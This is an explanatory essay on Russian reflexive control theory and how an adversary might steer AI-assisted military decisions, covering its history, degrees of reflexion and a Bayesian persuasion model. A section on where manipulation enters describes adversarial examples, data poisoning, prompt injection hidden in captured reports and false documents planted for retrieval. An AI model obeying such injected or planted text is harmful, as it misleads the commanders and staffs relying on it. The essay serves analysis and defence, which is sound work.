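# How reflexive control could steer AI-assisted decisions, and how to defend against it

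## Reflexive control and AI-assisted decisions: the basic ideas

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian theory about steering an opponent's decisions. One side, the initiator, chooses the decision it wants the other side, the target, to make. It then feeds the target information that makes this decision look sensible. According to *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine war* (de Kievit, 2023), the mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre coined the term in 1965, and Soviet officers developed the idea for military use. Armed forces, hospitals and companies now let AI software sort their evidence and propose what to do, so an initiator can try to influence the software as well as the person who makes the final decision.

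In Lefebvre's formulation, reflexive control means that one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another, according to *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004). Thomas, an American analyst of Russian military thought, defines it more fully as conveying specially prepared information to a partner or opponent to incline him to voluntarily make a decision the initiator has already chosen. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) gives a plainer version, in which the opponent does something for himself that he is really doing for the initiator.

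The folktale of Br'er Rabbit and the briar patch illustrates the basic idea of reflexive control. Br'er Fox has caught Br'er Rabbit and is deciding how to kill him. Rabbit begs Fox to hang him, drown him or skin him, anything but throw him into the briar patch. Fox wants to hurt Rabbit as badly as he can, so he throws him into the thorns, where Rabbit grew up, and Rabbit escapes. Nobody forced Fox, and he reasoned quite well from what he wanted and what he had heard, but Rabbit had chosen what Fox heard. Chwe (2005), in *Rational Choice and the Humanities*, reads the Br'er Rabbit stories and other African-American trickster tales as early primers in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

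Fox's aim stays the same throughout, but he comes to value one of his options differently. This fits de Goeij's (2023) description, in *Reflexive Control*, of the method as changing the other side's perceptions of its own utilities, meaning how much each outcome is worth to it. The information can also be true. A card sharp who deliberately loses the first few hands gives the victim real money and a true record of winning, and the victim raises the stakes. A tailored signal is a signal, true or false, that the initiator designs to produce a particular response from a particular target.

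### Hiding, sabotage and ordinary deception

Suppose a headquarters is defending a front with a northern and a southern sector. It holds one brigade in reserve until the commander decides where it is needed most. The opponent intends to attack in the south and wants the brigade to go north.

To use reflexive control, the opponent has to give this particular staff reasons it will find convincing to expect the main attack in the north, so that the commander orders the brigade north as a matter of professional judgement. This is more demanding than hiding, sabotage or deception that aims only to confuse. Hiding the southern tanks under camouflage nets would deny the headquarters information but give the commander no reason to move the brigade. If the opponent sabotaged the headquarters by jamming its radios or crashing its computers, the commander might reach the right decision but be unable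 to send the order. If it flooded the staff with contradictory reports about both sectors, the confused commander might send the brigade north, send it south, split it or leave it where it is.

An operation counts as reflexive control if the target freely makes one specific decision that the initiator chose beforehand. Kamphuis (2018) likewise sees the explicit goal of controlling the receiver's decisions as the core of the concept. Operations without this goal can use exactly the same means. Camouflage in the south, for example, may be part of a plan that also includes a show of force in the north. De Kievit counts even disrupting an opponent's decision-support systems as a mechanism of reflexive control, provided that it pushes the opponent into a predetermined action.

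Russian usage is looser than this test. Several of the definitions Thomas collected from Russian journals describe "forcing" the enemy, and the methods in the Russian literature include blackmail and ultimatums, to which people hardly respond "voluntarily". The test is also hard for an outsider to apply. If the brigade goes north, the commander may have intended to send it there all along, so the movement alone is weak evidence of reflexive control. De Kievit's main case resembles the brigade example. He argues that before the invasion of February 2022, Russia tried to fix the attention of Ukraine's military leaders on the Donbas, in the east, to weaken the defences around Kyiv.

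### Decision aids in use in 2026

A decision aid is an AI system that sorts evidence, makes predictions or gives recommendations, while a person formally decides. Decision-support software goes back to the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Early systems followed elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Current ones use trained models, which are programs that get their behaviour from examples. For example, developers show a program many correctly labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A language model is a trained model that takes in text and produces text. It learns from a vast body of writing to predict what comes next.

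The best-documented military aid is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US government. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and that officials put its workload at about 6 million pages of text a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official there credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, but that figure does not measure how often the targets were correctly identified. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has also replaced "six, eight,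 ten" older systems for analysing data. An initiator who gets one false item into the shared system can therefore reach staffs that used to work from separate ones.

Russia has chosen narrower tools. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs that turn drone footage into coordinates and then into firing data for artillery. They cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. Russia's defence minister announced Svod, a broader system for tactical awareness, in August 2025. Under Russian doctrine, AI forecasts and recommends, and the commander decides.

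Israel uses AI targeting systems called Lavender and Gospel. Lavender gives people a risk score based on their phone records, social media connections and changes of address, while Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Wood and colleagues note that outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike. China is adopting such systems too, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

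Similar systems are used in civilian life. Trading software reads prices and news and proposes orders, a clinical aid suggests a diagnosis from scans and notes, and a hiring tool ranks applicants. A rival trader may gain from a particular order, a drug supplier from a particular diagnosis, and an applicant from a high ranking.

### A decision in six steps

The decision pipeline is the chain of processing between the battlefield and the commander's order. Its six steps are sensing, classification, combination of sources, recommendation, human choice, and feedback from the results.

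Sensing provides the raw data. Drones, satellites, radio receivers and patrols collect video frames, radar returns, intercepted calls and written reports. For example, a drone films dark shapes beneath a line of trees in the northern sector, and a receiver picks up more radio traffic than it did last week.

Classification turns that material into labels. An image model marks the shapes as tanks and attaches a confidence score. A language model translates the intercepted calls and condenses each one to a line or two. After that, the staff works mostly with the labels. The map shows eleven tanks in a wood, and an officer who doubts them has to find the frames behind the symbol.

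In the third step, the software combines the sources into one picture. Wood and colleagues describe a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that takes in satellite, radar and acoustic data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, sends an alert when a condition set by the user is met, and answers questions in plain English. Software that answers questions often relies on retrieval. When a user asks a question, it looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model to base its answer on. CSIS reports that by mid-2025 retrieval had become the dominant design among Russian civilian developers, and that more than a third of AI-related job advertisements in Russia mentioned it.

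Combining sources can also create false confidence if they are not independent. Suppose the staff at first thinks attacks in the north and south are equally likely, and each of three reports is twice as likely to appear if the attack is coming in the north. If the reports are independent, the odds on the north rise to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. If all three reports trace back to the same row of vehicles, they count as one report, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the staff needs provenance, a checkable record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it.

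Next, the aid recommends options. For the reserve, it might list three (send the brigade north, hold it, split it) with a forecast of losses and ground for each. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines a similar process for targeting. Analysts receive a ranked list in which every entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians, and they can ask for new options when the target starts to move. This process is getting faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one example.

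The commander can then accept the first option, pick another or ask for more evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the commander is less free than it appears, because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". It is hard to choose an option that never reached the list. Time is also short. Epic Fury's 13,000 targets averaged roughly one every four minutes, day and night, though many staffs shared the work.

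Finally, the brigade moves, the attack comes or doesn't, and the headquarters records what happened. Those records inform the next decision and may also become training data. CSIS found that in 2025 the Russian military began gathering drone video, operators' telemetry and strike results into labelled training datasets. The opponent watches too, and if its drones see the brigade on the road north, it learns that its signals worked. A feedback channel is any means by which the initiator can see whether the target believed a signal and acted on it.

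### Where manipulation enters

Russian writers call the target's whole way of sorting information its filter. In 2004, Thomas already counted both people and computers as part of it. An initiator can exploit each step of the pipeline in a different way.

The oldest method of deception is the decoy, such as a dummy tank or a staged column of trucks, which the sensor records accurately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in a way a person would not notice, so that a trained model misreads it. The alteration can be made to the object itself, such as a pattern on a vehicle's roof, or to the image file before it reaches the model.

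Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the resulting errors can be subtle and hard to detect afterwards. In the example, an opponent might let the headquarters "destroy" dummy tanks for months, so that the next version of the model learns from the records that dummies are tanks.

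Prompt injection, which is specific to language models, is text inside the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the documents to consult both reach the model as text, with no firm barrier between them. An instruction hidden in a captured report could therefore change how an assistant summarises all the other reports. An initiator can also plant a false document, with no hidden instruction, where the model's retrieval system will find it.

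Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. It occurs without an attacker, but it can help one, because an error from an earlier step has to get past the commander to affect the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be worst when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the tempo is high.

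None of these techniques is reflexive control by itself. If a model mislabels a truck as a tank, the error may change nothing, or it may lead the commander to hold the brigade back when the initiator wanted it to move. For it to be reflexive control, the false label has to influence how information is combined, what the system recommends and what the commander chooses, so that the commander gives the order the initiator picked at the start. The table shows where each form of manipulation enters this process and where its effect first appears.

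| Form of manipulation | Where it enters | Where the effect first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy or staged activity | Sensing | Classification |
| Adversarial example | Sensing, or the image file on its way to classification | Classification |
| Data poisoning | Results that feed back, or any other source of training data | Classification or recommendation, after the next round of training |
| False document planted for retrieval | Combination of sources | Recommendation |
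| Prompt injection | Any step at which a language model reads outside text, chiefly combination of sources | The model's summary or recommendation |
| Exploitation of automation bias | Human choice | Human choice |

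## The Russian theory and its extension from commanders to computers

Reflexive control grew out of an attempt to automate military decisions. In the early 1960s Lefebvre worked at the First Computer Centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, where most researchers looking for ways to optimise decision-making used game theory. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, reports that Lefebvre proposed a different design in 1963. One part simulated his own side's decisions, another simulated the adversary's, and a third chose what to do.

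Critics of the proposal held that planners should base decisions on a guaranteed result, the least a side can get whatever the enemy does, and not on a prediction of the enemy's choice. Lefebvre answered that planners could shape that choice as well as predict it. The adversary decides using information about the battlefield and both sides' troops, so a side that alters this information can lead him to a decision that looks optimal to him but benefits that side. In 1964 Lefebvre added a notation that put indices on goals, maps, doctrines and decisions, which let researchers write one side's idea of the other side's map in a few symbols.

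### Four periods

Thomas divides the theory's history into four periods. The research period ran from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. According to Chotikul, a KGB agent named Panov published a classified report on Lefebvre's work in 1968, and Lefebvre said the subject became secret soon afterwards. Lefebvre emigrated to the United States in 1974. Two senior officers, Druzhinin and Kontorov, claimed in a 1976 book on military systems engineering that reflexive control was widely used in teaching, politics, diplomacy and administration.

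A practical period followed and lasted until the early 1990s. Its main military author was Major General M. D. Ionov, who had started writing on the subject in the 1970s. Thomas reports that no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term then, so Ionov wrote about "control of the enemy". However, Chotikul found in 1986 that Soviet officers' handbooks mentioned reflexive control quite often and treated it as a familiar topic. These accounts are difficult to reconcile, so it is hard to say how far the idea had spread among ordinary officers.

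Thomas calls the third period, in the early to mid-1990s, psychological-pedagogical, and the fourth, from the late 1990s, psycho-social. Russian civilians and officials founded a journal, *Reflexive Processes and Control*, in February 2001. In 2019, Thomas found that the term was still in use. A Russian collection of military definitions from 2018 has an entry for the "information packet", a single technique for passing the enemy a risk, a motive or a stereotype. But in 2015 two Russian authors, Kazakov and Kiriushin, were still urging the army to create a dedicated force to study opponents and send them such packets. This suggests that the theory was better established in the journals than in the army's organisation.

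### The filter and its weak link

Colonel S. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that a commander's idea of the situation depends on both intelligence reports and the commander's filter, a stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience. To describe an enemy's filter, an initiator would study the enemy's favourite combat techniques, way of organising operations and psychology. The chief task of reflexive control is then to find and exploit the filter's weak link.

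In the example of the reserve brigade, suppose the staff distrusts intercepted radio calls because an enemy can easily fake them, but has learned from experience that bridging equipment moves up before a main attack. Fake radio traffic about a northern attack would achieve little. A few bridging vehicles beside a northern river would be much more convincing, because the staff knows what they usually mean. An enemy can therefore exploit professional knowledge even when it is sound.

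According to Chotikul, Soviet writers on *maskirovka* (camouflage, concealment and deception) also required a deception to fit both the enemy's strategic assumptions and his view of Soviet doctrine. An initiator can try to shape those assumptions years in advance. In 1997 Major General A. F. Klimenko wrote that Russia's published military doctrine had a reflexive function. If foreign staffs learn from it how Russia intends to fight, Russia has some influence over what they will later find plausible.

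### Degrees of reflexion

The degree of reflexion is the number of layers of "what they think I think" that a side takes into account. Leonenko's version, as Thomas explains it, has two sides, A and B, with opposing goals. If A ignores B's behaviour, A's degree is 0. If A models B but assumes that B ignores A, A's degree is 1. If B has degree 1 and A takes this into account, A's degree is 2, and so on.

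In the brigade example, A is the attacker and B is the defending headquarters. At degree 0, A attacks in the south because the roads are better there. At degree 1, A assumes that B keeps its reserve brigade where a standing plan puts it, perhaps near a northern railway junction, so A attacks in the south, far from the brigade.

Suppose B has degree 1. It watches A's preparations, assumes they are genuine and sends the brigade to meet them. An attacker at degree 2 knows this and stages preparations in the north. Taken strictly, these definitions imply that feeding the enemy information becomes useful only at degree 2, because signals cannot steer a side that ignores them.

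If B also reaches degree 2, it suspects that the northern preparations are staged. An attacker at degree 3 could then gather its real tanks openly in the south and let B dismiss them as decoys.

Leonenko expected the side with the higher degree to have the best chance of winning. But reasoning too many steps ahead can be a mistake. If the attacker displays its real tanks in the south and B believes what it sees, B sends its brigade south, where it meets the attack. The attacker needs to be one step ahead of the degree B is using, but may not know what that degree is. Game theorists have formal models of such layered reasoning.

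Lefebvre assigned degrees to whole countries, telling Chotikul that American society had a "rank of reflection" of 0 and Soviet society a rank of 1. She gives no measurement to support these numbers, which are best read as an émigré's impression.

### Methods and risk

In 1995 Ionov described four basic methods of controlling an enemy by passing him information. The table gives some of his examples, as Thomas reports them, and applies each method to the reserve brigade.

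| Method | Some of Ionov's examples | Possible use against the reserve brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Shows of force, ultimatums, higher alert levels, limited strikes | Strike northern supply depots so that the sector seems to need help |
| False information about the situation | Mock installations, deliberately lost documents, weakness displayed at a strong point | Let a patrol "lose" a map of a northern attack |
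| Influence on the decision algorithm | Exercises that seem to follow routine plans, a deliberately distorted doctrine, strikes on key figures | Hold exercises for years that always open with a northern attack |
| Change of decision time | An unexpected start to combat, background on a similar conflict that prompts a hasty decision | Open fire in the north at night, before reports from the south arrive |

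Ionov used "algorithm" to mean the procedure by which a staff reaches a decision. When the staff uses a decision aid, part of that procedure is literally an algorithm. His other categories are so broad that they seem to cover almost any hostile act. The category of pressure, for example, includes forming coalitions and officially declaring war.

Ionov did not expect control to be reliable, because the enemy might discover the attempt and take countermeasures. He thought better reconnaissance technology made discovery more likely. He expected the best results when the initiator already knew the enemy's original plan. Coalitions made the task harder, because each member state has its own aims and ways of thinking.

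In 1987 the American analyst Clifford Reid compiled a list of ten mechanisms from Soviet sources. Its main addition is a more detailed account of what an initiator can falsify, which includes the initiator's goal, doctrine and perception of the situation as well as the situation itself. In the brigade example, the attacker could leak an internal report expressing worry about weak defences in the north, and let the headquarters deduce what the attacker will do. Reid also includes steering a fight between two other parties, controlling an opponent who is himself using reflexive control, and controlling one "whose doctrine is game theory". This last kind of opponent is a precursor of the automated target because he calculates by a known rule.

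In 1997, Colonel S. A. Komov listed methods of reflexive control by their effect, including distraction, overload, paralysis, exhaustion, division, pacification, provocation and pressure. His list widens the range of targets to include alliances and governments. Division convinces a member of an alliance that it must act against the coalition's interests, and pressure discredits a government in the eyes of its own population. Overload swamps the enemy with messages or conflicting information, but it counts as reflexive control only if the initiator knows which decision will result.

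In 1999 the naval officer Captain First Rank F. Chausov proposed a measure of the risk that an attempt at reflexive control fails, based on the difference between two estimates. One is guaranteed effectiveness, the lowest result a plan can produce whatever the enemy does. The other is situational effectiveness, the result the commander projects for the course of events he is planning on. The wider the gap, the more the plan depends on the enemy behaving as intended.

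Suppose the attacker can put all its forces into the south. The attack has an 80 per cent chance of success if the brigade goes north and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so the gap is 60 points. A cautious plan has a 50 per cent chance either way, so its gap is zero. Chausov's measure shows that the first plan is riskier, but whether the risk is worth taking also depends on how likely the deception is to work. If that probability is *p*, the first plan succeeds with a probability of 20 + 60*p* per cent, so it beats the cautious plan only if *p* is above one half. Chausov thus uses the guaranteed result, which Lefebvre's critics defended in 1963, as the baseline for measuring risk.

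### Leonenko on computers

Leonenko thought computers could make reflexive control either harder or easier. They process data and calculate options quickly and accurately, so an opponent who uses them can more easily see through an attempt at control. But they lack human intuition, which may sometimes make the attempt more likely to succeed. He noted that reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems are "impassive" and do not perceive what a person reacts to, so he wanted Russian forces to act against such equipment as well as against people.

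Both effects are plausible in the brigade example. A program could compare the northern build-up with months of fuel delivery records and detect that the "tanks" are using no fuel. An officer might feel that the build-up was too easy to find, but a program that only counts vehicles would not flag this unless its developers had built in some equivalent check.

An early experiment tested the optimistic half of the argument, that calculation can expose deception. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes RAID, a program with a component for spotting enemy deceptions. It used game theory and compared what the enemy would give up to attempt a deception with what it would gain if the deception worked. In the first phase of trials, the people playing the enemy attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the human staff identified three, but the difference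 is not statistically significant. Neither side had hidden forces in these trials, so the program only had to detect feints. RAID belongs to an older generation of software, so the result is weak evidence about the trained models of 2026. But it doesn't support the idea that calculation alone exposes most deceptions.

Like Leonenko, other Russian authors extended the theory to computers. In 2006 V. N. Karankevich wrote that the spread of information technology in command systems opened them to reflexive control, since an attacker could replace true data with false. Jaitner and Kantola, in *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations*, explain that this step was easy for Russian theorists because they understand information as both technical data and what people think. The "information resources" that an initiator may target are therefore technological as well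 as human.

### Tikhanychev's inverse problem

The clearest statement of the problem for AI-assisted decisions comes from Oleg Tikhanychev, a manager at the Russian company Technoserv. In *Battlefield informatization*, he wants to control the information that the enemy's command system collects by itself, so that the system's own processing leads the enemy to a decision planned in advance. He sets aside two familiar approaches, hacking the system to change its data and simply misleading the enemy commander. The Russian original, *Информатизация поля боя* (Тиханычев, 2024), appeared in its journal's second issue of 2024. Tikhanychev submitted it in July 2021 but must have revised it later, because it mentions ChatGPT.

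He starts from the premise that older methods of deception were designed "by man and against man". His example is American deception planning, which has two linked loops of seeing, thinking and doing, one for the deceiver and one for the enemy. It assumes that a person collects and interprets the information at every stage. In modern headquarters, software does much of this work and often gives the operator a result without explaining how it got there.

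Tikhanychev poses an inverse problem, in which the initiator starts with the behaviour it wants from the enemy and works out what information would produce it, rather than predicting what the enemy will do with given information. He treats the enemy's system as a black box, meaning the initiator knows or assumes how it responds to inputs but not necessarily how it works inside.

The problem can be written in one line. Let *u* be the information that the initiator cannot change, such as the terrain and the real positions of units the enemy has already found. Let *v* be the information it can change, *Q* the enemy's processing, and *r* the wanted result. The task is to find a *v* such that

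*Q*(*u*, *v*) = *r*.

In the brigade example, *r* is a recommendation to send the reserve north, and *v* might include dummy vehicles, radio traffic and published statements. Tikhanychev describes this with a Hoare triple, a computer science notation for the conditions that must hold before a program runs and those that will hold after it finishes.

One reason for optimism, according to Tikhanychev, is that developers of military AI usually start from one of a few ready-made models. An opponent can obtain similar models, study how they respond and infer something about the enemy's system. He also points to small successes outside war. For example, protesters in the United States immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This worked without access to the cars' code, but it only made them stop, and leading a headquarters to one particular decision is much harder.

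Tikhanychev admits that this has not been achieved. He writes that suitable mathematical methods exist but nobody has applied them to the problem in this form, and he describes his own solution only "in the most general form". He says the main difficulty is formalising the situation. His remark that the step "has not yet been taken" refers only to NATO forces acquiring the means to modify an enemy's information and manage its supply. He thinks recent conflicts may show signs of such techniques but considers it too early to judge.

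Each term in the equation poses a practical obstacle. The initiator does not know everything the enemy has already seen, so *u* is uncertain. *Q* changes whenever the enemy updates a model or adds a sensor. A *v* that works in theory may be impossible to stage, or look absurd to a human analyst. *r* is only a recommendation, and the commander still has to accept it.

### Does AI favour the finder or the deceiver?

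If AI makes hiding and faking much harder, Tikhanychev's problem may have no workable solution. American officers were making strong predictions like this decades ago. In 1996 the Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, expected that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. More recently, analysts including Rose Gottemoeller and James Johnson have argued that widespread sensors and AI together could expose even mobile missiles and submarines, because software will be able to combine many weak clues that no human staff could put together in time.

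Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue the opposite. They say commanders have usually planned deception haphazardly, and that AI could make it systematic. Their main technical example was the generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve by competing. Newer image generators have since largely replaced this technique, but they have made fakes more convincing, which supports the argument. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines" that plan decoys, false signals and the placement of real equipment together. They add that the hider can model its own forces from complete data, while the finder has to work with noisy and possibly false data.

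Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, reviews the book and explains its two main claims. The first is that an analyst needs some theory of which data to distrust, because extra data may also be unreliable and so cannot settle this by itself. The second is that interpreting more data takes more computation, and the answer has to arrive while it is still useful. If a headquarters has ten sightings, each either a real unit or a decoy, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. With forty sightings there are about 1.1 trillion. More data can rule out many of these, but the headquarters has to work out which ones.

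Lin also explains that the second claim concerns the worst possible case, and that real battlefields may be easier. A finder can often get a good approximate answer much faster than a perfect one, provided its assumptions about the problem are correct. But Geist and Blumenthal see those approximations as a weakness a deceiver could exploit.

In January 2026 the US research organisation RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), which examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report predicts that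 the fog of war will persist and perhaps thicken. The report proposes using AI to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage.

This support is only partly independent, since RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists the report among his publications. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents Geist as more cautious than those who expect AI to make disarming strikes possible. The debate remains open, and neither side has much battlefield evidence.

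Even if Geist and Blumenthal are right, AI may favour hiding without favouring reflexive control. A hider only has to confuse the finder, while the initiator of reflexive control has to know how the target thinks. The hider's advantage comes from knowing its own forces better than anyone else. In reflexive control, the target knows best how its own software and staff will respond, and the initiator has to work from noisy and incomplete data.

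### What the historical cases show

Thomas gives an example from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building, the White House. During a large demonstration, the police let protesters overrun a police communications post. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation on an unused frequency, in which two Interior Ministry officers discussed an imminent assault. One of them repeatedly said to get "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and to kill him if necessary. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and the former vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, came out on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station. This gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

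If it happened this way, it is a clear case of reflexive control. But according to a note in Thomas's article, he heard the story from an Interior Ministry lieutenant in Moscow in 1994. That ministry supposedly ran the operation, so the lieutenant had some reason to make it look clever. The story also doesn't prove that the broadcast led Khasbulatov and Rutskoi to send the crowd to Ostankino. They may never have heard it, or may have already decided to send the crowd there. A warning of an assault could just as well have led them to surrender or barricade the doors, so it is unclear whether the planners had decided in advance to provoke the call to seize the station.

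The Sarajevo case is weaker. In August 1995 a mortar shell killed dozens of people at the city's Markale market, and news reports blamed Bosnian Serb forces. Thomas cites Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of Sector Sarajevo, who said that analysis of the crater contradicted the original reports. Demurenko considered the incident an excellent example of reflexive control, staged to confuse decision-makers. But in its December 2007 trial judgment against Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that his corps had fired the shell.

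That finding removes the basis for calling the shelling a staged provocation. Even Demurenko said he was not claiming the Serbs were innocent. His account would also fail the test for reflexive control, because he doesn't identify an initiator or the decision the initiator wanted.

Thomas also reports that the Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles with warheads built to look enormous in front of foreign attachés, partly to make Western scientists waste time trying to copy the technology. His source is a 1999 Moscow newspaper article, and he does not show that any Western laboratory fell for the fakes. Some Russians regard the US Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as American reflexive control that tricked Moscow into ruinous spending. Such cases are easy to construct afterwards, because almost any damaging decision can look like something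 an opponent planned.

Russia's actions in Ukraine after 2014 provide a better-documented but more modest case. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* argues that Moscow used reflexive control to keep Western governments out of the conflict, hiding its troops' identity and its goals. But the institute adds that Western leaders "mostly wanted" to stay out anyway, and that the same techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia. A text published by NSI, a US research firm, repeats this passage and calls the results mixed. This evidence suggests that reflexive control can strengthen an inclination the target already has, but does not show that it can create one.

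Knowing the theory did not keep Russia from misjudging its opponent either. In *When Russia Deceived Itself*, Wadenstrom asks how a state with a long tradition of manipulating others' decisions could make one of its most important decisions, to invade Ukraine, based on a distorted picture of reality. Any initiator sees its target through its own filter, and if it misreads the target as a result, the signals it tailors will rest on the same mistake.

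### Is it different from ordinary deception?

Some authors see little new in reflexive control. OTH Journal (2017), a publication on military strategy, says the concept "has been around for ages". It gives the example of the American general Nathanael Greene, who split his army during the Revolutionary War to force a favourable decision on his British opponent, Cornwallis. OODA Loop, a security news site, describes the theory as a Russian repackaging of ideas usually associated with Sun Tzu.

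The definitions of deception and reflexive control also overlap. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception in computer security, quotes the US military's definition of deception, which includes "causing the adversary to take specific actions (or inactions)". This is very close to reflexive control's aim of leading an adversary to a decision chosen in advance. Thomas remarks that the first seven of Reid's ten mechanisms are essentially principles of deception. Chotikul quotes a Soviet definition that counts "deceit in general" as reflexive control, which leaves no boundary between the two.

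Defenders of the distinction have several replies. Martínez Pontijas (2020), in *Control reflexivo*, argues that the concept is much more than disinformation, and Wadenstrom says it goes a step beyond concealment because it aims to shape the adversary's decision. Thomas contrasts it with "perception management", the closest American term, because the Russian version seeks to control the subject and not just to manage it. Chotikul says it differs from other forms of influence in scope, purpose and intensity. These replies mostly describe greater ambition, and would not persuade a sceptic who has read the American definition, which also includes the aim of producing a specific action.

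A better reply is that reflexive control does not have to involve deception. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises the theory of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who divide deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". Greene really did split his army, and Cornwallis could respond to the true situation. Ionov's threats and ultimatums can also be sincere. This makes reflexive control broader than deception, but it doesn't make it new, because generals have always tried to leave their opponents with only bad options.

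Lefebvre's attempt to calculate an opponent's decision remains distinctive. He sought to write down the opponent's picture of the situation, including his picture of you, and derive the signal that would change his decision. Chotikul anticipates the objection that nobody can reduce human thought to exact quantities. She concedes that this may be true, but replies that the theory still trains its users to study the enemy and think through moves and countermoves. Decision aids weaken the objection somewhat, because part of the target's reasoning now runs as software. An initiator who obtains a similar model can test signals on it thousands of times before using one, although the commander who reads the recommendation is still as hard to calculate as he was in 1963.

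## The mathematics of making an opponent choose what you want

Lefebvre hoped to calculate the signal that would lead an opponent to a chosen decision. Economists and computer scientists have since solved several simplified versions of this problem. The best known is Bayesian persuasion, in which one side designs the evidence the other will see, and the other reasons about it without error. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50 per cent.

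### A target that makes no mistakes

The same numbers apply to the reserve brigade. Suppose an army allied with the initiator will attack in the north with probability 0.3 and otherwise in the south. The headquarters sends its brigade north if it believes the probability of a northern attack is at least 0.5. The initiator does not control where its ally attacks. It wants the brigade to go north in either case so that it can seize a southern bridge the brigade guards, just as the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

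With no further information, the headquarters leaves the brigade where it is. If the initiator always revealed the truth, the brigade would go north 30 per cent of the time. The initiator can do better by fixing a rule in advance that links its signals to the truth. If the attack comes in the north, the initiator always sends "north". If the attack comes in the south, the initiator sends "north" with probability *q* and "south" otherwise.

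Over 1,000 such occasions, 300 attacks come in the north and 700 in the south. The headquarters sees "north" 300 + 700*q* times, and the signal is true 300 times. After seeing "north", it therefore puts the probability of a northern attack at

300 / (300 + 700*q*).

The brigade moves only if a "north" signal has at least a 0.5 probability of being true, so 700*q* cannot exceed 300. The initiator picks the largest value that meets this limit, *q* = 3/7. The "north" signal then appears 600 times in 1,000, so the brigade moves 60 per cent of the time.

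No other rule can make the headquarters move more often. It moves only when a northern attack is at least as likely as not, so at least half of its moves must coincide with real northern attacks. There are only 300 of those, so it can move at most 600 times. Kamenica and Gentzkow express the same limit in terms of the headquarters' updated beliefs, which must average out to its starting belief: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

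The headquarters has no reason to ignore the signals either, since following them loses it nothing on average. If it never moved the brigade, it would be right 700 times in 1,000. If it follows the signals, it is right all 400 times it leaves the brigade in place and 300 of the 600 times it moves it, also 700 in total. The initiator gets its way twice as often as it would by telling the truth.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the target knows the rule and the initiator cannot break it. When the attack is coming in the south and the rule calls for the signal "south", the initiator would much rather send "north". If it always sent "north", the signal would carry no information, and a headquarters that understood this would never move. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider the assumption reasonable in court because American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours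 the accused, but an enemy has no such duty.

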